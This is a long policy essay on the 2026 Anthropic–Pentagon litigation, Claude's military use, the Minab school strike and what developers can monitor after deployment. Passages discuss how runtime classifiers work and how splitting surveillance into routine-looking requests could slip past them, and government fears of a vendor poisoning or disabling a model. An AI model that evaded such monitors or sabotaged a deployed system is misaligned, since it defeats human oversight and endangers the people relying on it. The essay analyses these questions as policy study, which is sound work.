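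According to Lawfare, a company challenging an exclusion under the 2018 act must petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in a trial court in San Francisco, along with the social media orders. It filed both cases on March 9. Neither court could free the company completely, because striking down one designation would leave the other in force.

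### The first rulings

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order or the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The Pentagon could still lawfully stop using Claude and switch suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

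On April 8, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

The court denied Anthropic's request for a stay without yet deciding whether the designation was legal. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, who celebrated the order but mistakenly described it as a "stay" that let the government designate Anthropic.

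Under the two orders, civilian agencies could use Claude again and defense contractors could keep Anthropic as a supplier for unrelated work, but the 180-day removal continued inside the Pentagon.

### Mythos

On April 7, the day before the D.C. Circuit's order, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how they might work together on Mythos.

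According to news reports from about that time in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to deploy it. If those reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting one Anthropic model while the rest of the department was removing another.

The government gave Lin no evidence to explain this. It could have argued that using a model to find flaws in software is less dangerous than building one into the systems used to run a war. That distinction is sensible, but it doesn't fit the ban Trump had announced in February, which covered every use by every agency.

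### Judge Lin's judgment of August 27

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She first held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin replied that Anthropic had also been publicly debating how far the government should use advanced AI.

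Lin's best evidence of motive was the officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael cited the company's hostile conduct in the press as a reason for the designation. Lin also noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and granted the company a high security clearance.

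The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. The ultimatum gives that argument some support, because Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term, not that it stop speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, partly because Hegseth made the threat only after the dispute became public. She also pointed to the government's later claim that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract said, which implied that signing would not have removed the supposed risk. The evidence fits mixed motives better than a single one. But the government had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties without Anthropic's speech, and it had little evidence of this for the boycott, which reached far beyond the Pentagon.

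The government often has more freedom to respond to speech by its contractors than to speech by the general public. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because banning private companies from dealing with each other is different from ending a contract. She added that the government would lose even under the more lenient test.

### Notice and the meaning of "adversary"

Lin also found that the government violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it the reasons or a chance to answer. She relied on an August 18 D.C. Circuit decision, which held that the Pentagon owed this kind of notice to Hesai, a laser sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company.

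Giving Anthropic notice might have changed the result. Michael's main fear was that the company could access a deployed model and switch it off or alter it. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no such access, and the government did not rebut it and dropped the point. By the summer, the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, so the only remaining difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

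Lin held that Congress's concern in section 3252 was covert attacks by hostile actors. In her view, a supplier that openly insists on a contract term isn't committing sabotage, and a single question about an operation didn't suggest that sabotage was likely. She thought the government's reading would let a secretary designate any supplier who seemed difficult.

The Pentagon had broken procedural rules too. Congress requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and to explain to lawmakers why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to congressional committees contained no such explanation. Department regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was leading the negotiations with Anthropic.

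The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorized it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump lacked the power to issue his order, and she ruled for five agencies, including NASA, on one administrative claim because they had taken only interim steps. She granted a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by a week.

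The next day, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, criticized the judgment in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin had left it free to do, but it doesn't justify Trump's ban at civilian agencies.

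### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation a month later by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central holding, that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national security risk of the kind the statute covers. The risk came from the department or its contractors continuing to build Claude into the department's information systems.

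Katsas reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and concluded that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 act or the Constitution. He and Rao had signaled this approach at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both concerns could be raised about every large language model, including those that have replaced Claude, so they don't by themselves justify singling out Anthropic. At the hearing, the two judges based that distinction on the government's lack of trust in the company.

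Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that it did, but the word "not" is evidently missing, since that argument would have supported the majority. She had already criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing.

The wording of the statutes explains part of the split between the courts. Under section 4713, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. A company that retrained its model to refuse certain lawful orders would arguably "manipulate" the product even if its motives were good. Critics doubt that Congress meant to go that far. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

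Differences in wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had violated the First and Fifth Amendments, while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in a designation that arose from the same events. Lin also saw no emergency that excused the lack of notice. But the appeals court upheld an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon meant to keep using Claude for up to six months. The time needed to replace software during a war might explain those six months, but it doesn't explain why the department couldn't have given Anthropic a few days to respond.

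The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves other contractors less certain of where they stand.

### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's judgment and with earlier rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

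Full-court rehearings are rare, but this petition has better prospects than most. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch, and he expects the full court to rehear this case too. The court had apparently not acted on the petition when he wrote on November 20.

In California, the government's appeal of the March injunction was due to resume once the D.C. Circuit ruled, but the August judgment has replaced that temporary order. To overturn the judgment, the government would ordinarily have to file a new appeal within 60 days. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin on the constitutional questions while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take up the dispute.

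| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, March 26 | Stay denied, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation lawful, September 25 |
| Who seeks further review | The government, of the March injunction | Anthropic, by its petition of October 13 |

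As the rulings stand, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems, but the government can't enforce Trump's ban or Hegseth's wider boycott.

### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude ended at the start of September. Removal from classified systems was nearly complete that month, and by early October the department had told the BBC that it no longer used Anthropic's products.

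The removal took longer than the tone of the February orders suggested. The military kept relying on Claude for months, during a war, after Hegseth had declared its maker a threat. None of the court rulings describes any sabotage during that time. The department had searched for malicious changes to Anthropic's software, but the government showed Lin no findings from that search.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

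Anthropic's clearest loss is its Pentagon business, including the July 2025 award. Accounts differ on when the contracts ended. The Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled them after the March designation, but the government told Lin during the summer that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

Anthropic's estimates were much larger. If the government's measures took full effect, it expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Anthropic made these forecasts as a party to the lawsuit, and Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures before anyone could test the forecasts.

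Anthropic also had smaller losses outside defense. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. 1789 Capital, an investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

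Yet Anthropic's revenue rose, and the government cited reports of this from April and June to argue that the designation had done no real harm. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. That was fair in a case about legal injury, but Anthropic's growth after losing the Pentagon as a customer is still relevant to a developer deciding whether to refuse a similar demand. It is less clear whether the refusal itself attracted customers. The boycott of ChatGPT suggests that it won Anthropic some goodwill, but demand for AI was rising anyway.

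The result may not apply to other companies. Anthropic had a large commercial business and could afford to litigate in two courts at once. A small developer that sold mainly to the military would probably have had to sign or go out of business.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The agreements that Google and others signed that spring confirmed Hegseth's remark about having other vendors and show why a single developer has little bargaining power when its competitors will accept the term it refuses.

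Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Four technology trade associations, whose members had reason to fear similar treatment, also filed in support. The dispute may have improved OpenAI's contract, since public anger led to the March additions.

### What the courts did not decide

The litigation concerned the penalties imposed on Anthropic beyond the loss of contracts, and neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another vendor. Lin wrote that her injunction did not stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic, and Amodei had offered to help with a transition. If Hegseth had simply declined to renew, Anthropic would have lost the same defense work but had much less to sue over.

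The courts also had no reason to decide whether a usage limit binds the Pentagon once the Pentagon has accepted it. Lin described no breach of either of Anthropic's prohibitions, and the company did not ask her to enforce them. A developer whose limits are already in a signed contract would face questions that even a complete victory for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit would not answer, such as whether it has a contract with the agency itself and how it would learn of a breach on a classified network.

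## Arguments over who should set the limits

The courts ruled on how far the government could punish a supplier, but not on who should decide how the military uses AI. Pentagon officials say the elected government alone should decide. Anthropic says a developer may refuse to sell its model for some uses. Several legal scholars want Congress to write the rules. Critics of the war with Iran say Anthropic's limits left out the use that mattered most.

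### Accountability to voters

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut funding, but nobody elected Amodei. Michael, quoted by Toh and Mullins, said the country can't leave its military's rules "in the hands of one private company". Altman seems to accept this. He told OpenAI's staff in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer, speaking for the institute, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but said it can't expect to become "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI also argued that a vendor can be a risk without bad intentions, because if it can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology, troops may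 find the tool unavailable when they need it.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, opposed the threat to designate Anthropic. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that Trump's successor takes office in 2029 and has an AI supplier that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of Anthropic's supporters would want that president to be free to drop the supplier. The example supports a right to switch vendors, but not a right to force a vendor to comply.

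The main weakness in the Pentagon's argument is that elected officials have decided very little. Congress has not set substantive rules on which military uses of AI are acceptable, so "any lawful use" leaves most hard cases to executive-branch lawyers. They often work in secret, and voters can't punish officials for a surveillance program they have never heard of. The Pentagon could answer that congressional committees can examine secret programs, while no public body supervises Amodei's choices. That is a good reason to prefer public oversight to private oversight, provided that public oversight works. Warren's complaint in July that Congress had seen almost nothing of the May agreements suggests that it doesn't.

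### The comparison with arms makers

Rozenshtein writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then choose which missions it could fly. Arms makers rarely try to restrict their own government this way. They usually build to its specifications, often with its money, and have few other customers for a fighter.

Anthropic developed Claude mainly for commercial customers, and the Pentagon adopted it later. Federal purchasing rules treat such products differently from those developed for the military. Tillipman's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) explains that agencies buy AI by several routes, each of which gives the vendor different rights and bargaining power. On the most common route, agencies buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, which is not how they buy fighter jets.

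A buyer can also learn more by testing a fighter than by testing a language model. A fighter has a limited set of tasks, and the military spends years testing it on them. The same language model can summarize travel rules and rank targets, and doing the first well is little evidence that it will do the second well. Fighters like the F-35 have no close equivalent to a model's use in surveillance, such as searching the location records of a million Americans.

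Aircraft makers set safety limits, such as how much weight a wing can carry and how fast the aircraft can fly, and nobody thinks they are usurping the role of elected officials. Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons is partly a safety warning of the same kind. But an air force can exceed the manual's limits in an emergency without breaching a contract, while a customer bound by Anthropic's usage terms cannot ignore them without doing so.

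### What a seller may refuse

Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepts 98% to 99% of the military's uses, Fortune (2026) reported. He objected to autonomous weapons because the technology doesn't "show the judgment that a human soldier would show" and might fire on friendly troops or a civilian. "We don't want to sell something that we don't think is reliable," he said, as quoted in the newsletter Natural20. Because a developer has trained the model and watched it fail for many kinds of customers, the developer may recognize a weakness that a military buyer would miss.

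This argument doesn't work for surveillance, where the worry is that Claude would do the job well. Anthropic argues there that the law is too old. Rozenshtein agrees that Congress wrote the surveillance statutes long before AI could monitor millions of people at once, and says that "lawful" now covers much more than it did. Daniel Castro, writing in Tech Policy Press, also considers it important to distinguish the two limits, and connects the one on surveillance to well-established concerns about civil liberties.

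The trade associations that supported Anthropic made a commercial argument that doesn't depend on whether the company's red lines are wise. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they said the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a national security finding. They warned that if it can do that, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. The associations have an obvious interest in this argument, because their members sell to the government and want to keep negotiating terms with it, but it is still a plausible account of how a cautious supplier would react.

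A Pentagon official could reply that the military can better judge whether a model is fit for its work. The department and its cloud providers tested Claude on realistic prompts before deploying it, while Anthropic can't see how it performs once it is deployed. A manufacturer that doubts its product would normally warn the buyer and let the buyer decide.

Anthropic's best answer is that a seller doesn't have to prove its product unfit before declining to sell it. Rozenshtein agrees, but adds that the seller must then accept losing the government's business. The answer is sound, but it replaces a claim about expertise with one about freedom of contract. That freedom would equally protect a developer that refuses for bad reasons, such as the one in Rozenshtein's example that won't help process asylum claims.

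### The case for legislation

Tillipman calls the present system "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate whichever side wins a negotiation. The parties to a contract can change it without public debate. In March 2026, Americans learned about new limits on military surveillance from Altman's posts on X. The terms can also affect people who never deal with the military. The Pentagon is the federal government's largest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules elsewhere.

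Rozenshtein argues that Anthropic's refusal can't constrain the government, because the government will get unrestricted AI from another company. He writes that only legislation creates limits that survive "a change of AI supplier or the White House's occupant". He suggests that Congress specify which systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what developers must or must not build into them, and what the public should learn about their use. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, has also called attention to weak oversight. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) warned that the Pentagon was spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology so quickly that it could endanger civil liberties and lives without better safeguards.

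Congress may not act, and contracts can do some things better than statutes. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) defends purchasing as a way to govern military AI. International law already requires many states to review whether a new weapon is lawful, under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A purchasing requirement can influence the design earlier, by turning a legal principle into a technical specification. For example, a contract might specify exactly what a targeting system must record, where a statute would only require adequate records.

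This works when the buyer wants limits. In 2026, the Pentagon used its purchasing power to remove them, and no developer could make it write stricter specifications for itself. A statute could, and contracts could then add the detail, so the Lieber Institute's proposal fits well with Rozenshtein's. Legislation wouldn't settle everything, because the executive branch would still interpret it. Executive branch lawyers misread surveillance law for years when they defended the bulk collection of phone records, but a federal court could eventually correct them because the statute was public.

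### Target recommendations

Anthropic's red line on weapons covers systems that attack without a human decision, but not models that help choose targets for a person to approve. The US military's use of Claude has been much closer to the latter. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asked why a company that had taken "such a seemingly principled stand" on autonomous weapons had its model helping to select targets in Iran.

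Speed is the critics' main concern. US Central Command, which ran the war, hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by April 6, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, because many officers were working at once and may have prepared some of the targets beforehand. Still, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, had a similar worry: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

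A defender of the narrow red line would say that the officer who approves a strike remains responsible for it, and that a developer that banned all work on targeting would lose the work to a competitor with no red lines. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that even autonomous weapons could reduce casualties in some situations, in which case a wider ban might lead to more deaths.

Critics could ask for terms short of a total ban, such as requiring an officer to check how old the intelligence is before approving a target, or setting a minimum time for review. None of the published or reported clauses does this. Such terms would directly address rubber-stamping, but they would also involve a software company in the details of military procedure, which is what Pentagon officials most object to.

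### The Minab school strike

On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. He said the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". According to a summary in *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls* (Paul, 2026), he also described the case as a use that "doesn't even violate our red lines".

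The Next Web objected that Amodei couldn't know whether anyone had obeyed the principle if he didn't know what Claude had done. That is right about the strike itself, where he was guessing. But he didn't need inside knowledge for his other claim, that Anthropic's terms would have allowed Claude to help recommend the school as a target if a person approved it. The critics object to the terms because they allow this use.

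The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. President Trump said on March 7, without offering proof, that it was "done by Iran." The next day Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. ProPublica noted that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary US inquiry also found the United States at fault, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

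In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime (Le Poidevin, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

Accounts of the mission's legal finding differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes the mission as finding the crime of making a civilian object the target of an attack, while Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes a finding of an "indiscriminate attack". The mission also investigated a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd, so the quotations may concern different attacks. Anzalone adds that the mission believed the United States had aimed at the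 school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the military site next door. That doesn't establish that anyone involved knew the building was a school.

Old intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the mistake. The United States had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, wrote that an analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but the note never reached the people who chose targets. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency". These accounts come largely from unnamed sources and differ on whether a warning got through, but both describe the information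 as out of date.

AI's role is less certain. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people who took part in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site and that Maven then recommended it as a target. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site. However, the journalist Karen Hao told Science Friday that US officials in March had thought AI was unlikely to be to blame.

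Nobody has publicly shown that Claude handled the school's record. Reports disagree on Claude's role within Maven. The Decoder wrote that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Oman Observer reported that it works with Maven but does not directly create targets. It is also unclear who approved this target and what that person saw. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

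The Pentagon could answer most of these questions. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that it had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site. Yet in July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off for months on ordering a routine intelligence review. By late October, the department still had not published its findings, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

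If the reporting is right, people failed to check outdated data and trusted a ranked list too readily. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented those mistakes, however strictly Anthropic enforced it.

### Whether the law already forbids these uses

Current law doesn't forbid everything Anthropic fears. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so the company's red line on them could keep the Pentagon from doing something lawful. The law of war does protect schools, but a legal rule can't help much when the attacker's records list a school as a naval base, as they did at Minab.

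Surveillance law forbids more, but its clearest gap is purchased data. Tillipman points out that under an "any lawful use" contract, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". The evidence therefore favors Anthropic on this question. That doesn't mean a company should fill the gap, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI instead.

### Whether a vendor's limit endangers operations

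The Pentagon came to depend on Claude. The military reportedly used it in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order to stop using it, because nobody could remove it from classified systems overnight. A supplier that could switch off such a tool during a battle would be dangerous, but Lin found that Anthropic could not do this to deployed models.

No public evidence shows that a mission failed because of Anthropic's terms. Secrecy could partly explain the lack of evidence. But the government had strong reason to give the courts an example of such a failure, and the closest it came was an executive's question about an operation.

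A written clause can make a commander hesitate or call a lawyer, but a technical filter can stop the software from answering. AFPI's argument should therefore count more heavily against OpenAI, which says it controls its own safety stack, than against Anthropic's clauses. The Pentagon still signed with OpenAI, which suggests that it feared such a filter less than it claimed, or that it doubts OpenAI would ever block a lawful request.

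The military would still depend on its AI suppliers under any contract. Toh and Mullins argue that it mostly rents its AI and so has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise and take more control of its data systems, even though this would cost more at first. An "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon use a model without giving officers the skill to tell when the model is wrong.

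### Whether another vendor can take over

Altman predicted in March that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Within about two months, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. By October, it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Toh and Mullins wrote later that month that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. Two of the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing it date from March, when the work had barely begun, so the department's later statements are better evidence that it has switched. Those statements don't show whether the new models perform as well as Claude.

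Both sides' arguments are weaker if the Pentagon can replace a vendor, because that vendor's limits then pose less of a threat to operations but also do less to protect the public. The Anthropic case suggests that replacement takes months. A sudden refusal could therefore do harm during a war, and a limit that only one company sets will restrain the government for little longer than it takes to install another model.

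## What a developer can see and stop after deployment

A contract limit works only if someone notices a breach and can respond to it. The developer can do both on an ordinary commercial service, because the model runs on computers the developer controls or rents, but it may not be able to do either on a classified network. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose executives had to describe under oath the company's lack of control.

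### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

Many of the technical facts come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted them as undisputed. Anthropic can't read the prompts that Pentagon users type or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor assigns to those prompts. It also can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at the Pentagon reads the scores.

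Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, quotes sworn evidence that Anthropic "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". Classifiers sort prompts or answers into acceptable and suspect ones, and probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's staff also can't log into a Pentagon system to change a running model, and the company can't send the model an update without the Pentagon's approval. In practice, Anthropic can influence how Claude behaves for the Pentagon only before deployment.

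These statements come from an interested party, and no outside engineer is known to have checked them. But the government had strong reason to challenge them, and at first it did. Michael told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, apparently in part through engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that the Pentagon would supervise their work.

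In the California case, the government then offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and it relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing in its own argument. The government would normally have refuted Anthropic's technical account if it could, so the account is more reliable than most company statements. But it covers only the arrangements in early 2026, and a different contract could give a developer more access.

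### Why the same fact helped and hurt Anthropic

Ramasamy's evidence countered Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during combat. Michael had also claimed that the model might "drift", or get worse as the company fed it new data. The evidence countered this too, because a deployed model doesn't learn from new data. In its brief, Anthropic called its lack of access the "one critical fact" that ruled out the Pentagon's theory of an "operational veto", and said it had proposed contract language giving up any such veto.

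This defense also showed how little Anthropic could do to enforce its terms. A supplier with no access to a system can't sabotage it, but also can't tell whether an analyst is using its model to search Americans' location records. The sabotage argument persuaded Lin in California, but Anthropic did not prevail with it in the D.C. Circuit.

The only military use of Claude that Anthropic is publicly known to have questioned is the one its executive raised with a Pentagon software supplier. The court record doesn't show how the executive knew about the use, but the information can't have come from prompts, since Anthropic doesn't see them. Michael then cited the question as evidence against the company, so another developer might decide that asking is too risky.

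Anthropic kept some influence over future versions. It could refuse to supply a newer model or train the next one differently. The Pentagon could then keep using the old version, which would still work, or reject the new one after testing it. Withholding upgrades puts pressure on a customer when models improve quickly, but it takes months to have an effect and can't stop a particular operation.

### OpenAI's cloud deployment

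OpenAI says it has much more control. According to its published description of February 28, 2026, its agreement with the Pentagon covers only models that run in the cloud, behind a safety stack that OpenAI runs. The company says it will not put its models on edge devices such as drones or supply a version without safety training. It says this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. Engineers with security clearances will work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

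When a model is hosted in the cloud, every request passes through a data center, where a classifier can examine it before the model answers. If the model ran on a drone, the Pentagon would control the whole machine. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company can detect and block suspicious requests, and Anthropic could do neither with Claude Gov. OpenAI also says it stayed out of classified work until it thought such safeguards were ready.

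Cloud hosting does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, though OpenAI concludes that it does because these "would require edge deployment". A drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link does need a model on board. But a model in a data center could pick a target from a video feed and send the coordinates to a connected weapon without anyone approving them. Delays and jamming would make this impractical for many weapons, but not all. Cloud hosting therefore makes autonomous weapons harder to build with OpenAI's models, but the company still needs its classifiers or its contract to prevent those that remain practical.

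It is also unclear what the cleared staff will do. Being "in the loop" could mean reading suspicious prompts every day or helping users when the software fails. Anthropic said its own cleared engineers would do only what the Pentagon asked of them. OpenAI's engineers may have a wider role, but the company hasn't said whether they can see what users ask or stop a task.

Secrecy rules limit what a developer's cleared engineers could do about a suspicious request they saw on a classified network. They couldn't describe it to a manager who lacked a clearance or an official need to know. The company might then have to decide whether to end a contract over events that most of its leaders can't discuss.

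An engineer would also need the company's backing. At a staff meeting in March, Altman mentioned the strike on Iran and the invasion of Venezuela and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript that Beadon, Moody and colleagues quote on Techdirt. He was talking about whether an operation was a good idea, not about a breach of contract. But during a war, an objection to an operation may be hard to distinguish from a report that the operation breaks the terms, as Anthropic found when its executive asked a question.

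### What outsiders can confirm

Outsiders can confirm very little of OpenAI's account. The contract clauses it published cover permitted and forbidden uses but don't mention cloud hosting, classifiers or cleared staff, so the public has only OpenAI's summary of those parts. The contract also has a redacted section titled "System Oversight", but the title doesn't show whether OpenAI or the Pentagon does the overseeing.

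Amodei's description of these safeguards as "safety theater" deserves little weight by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized his leaked memo without giving any technical reasons for that description, and he was writing about a rival within hours of losing the customer to that company.

It is still doubtful how much a safety stack can catch, because a classifier processes only the text of a request and perhaps some earlier messages. It might well flag a request to follow a named American, but it would have more trouble with a thousand separate requests to summarize phone records, each of which looks like routine office work. Whether those requests add up to mass domestic surveillance depends on where the records came from, whose they are and what the agency does with the summaries, and the prompts may include none of this information.

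Claude Gov also shows that a monitor can run on a classified network without sending the developer any information. The value of OpenAI's classifiers therefore depends on who receives the alerts, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they go to its own staff or only to the Pentagon. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safety stack, including updates to the classifiers. But a later White House memorandum, from June 2026, requires agencies to make sure no vendor can materially change a system without the government's approval, and a stricter classifier could count as such a change.

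Google may run the same kinds of classifier as OpenAI, but its April agreement reportedly requires it to help adjust its filters when the government asks. If a filter blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen it. The filters could still catch accidents and misuse by individual employees, which the Pentagon also wants to prevent, but they would not stop a use that the Pentagon itself had approved.

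### Four ways to supply a model

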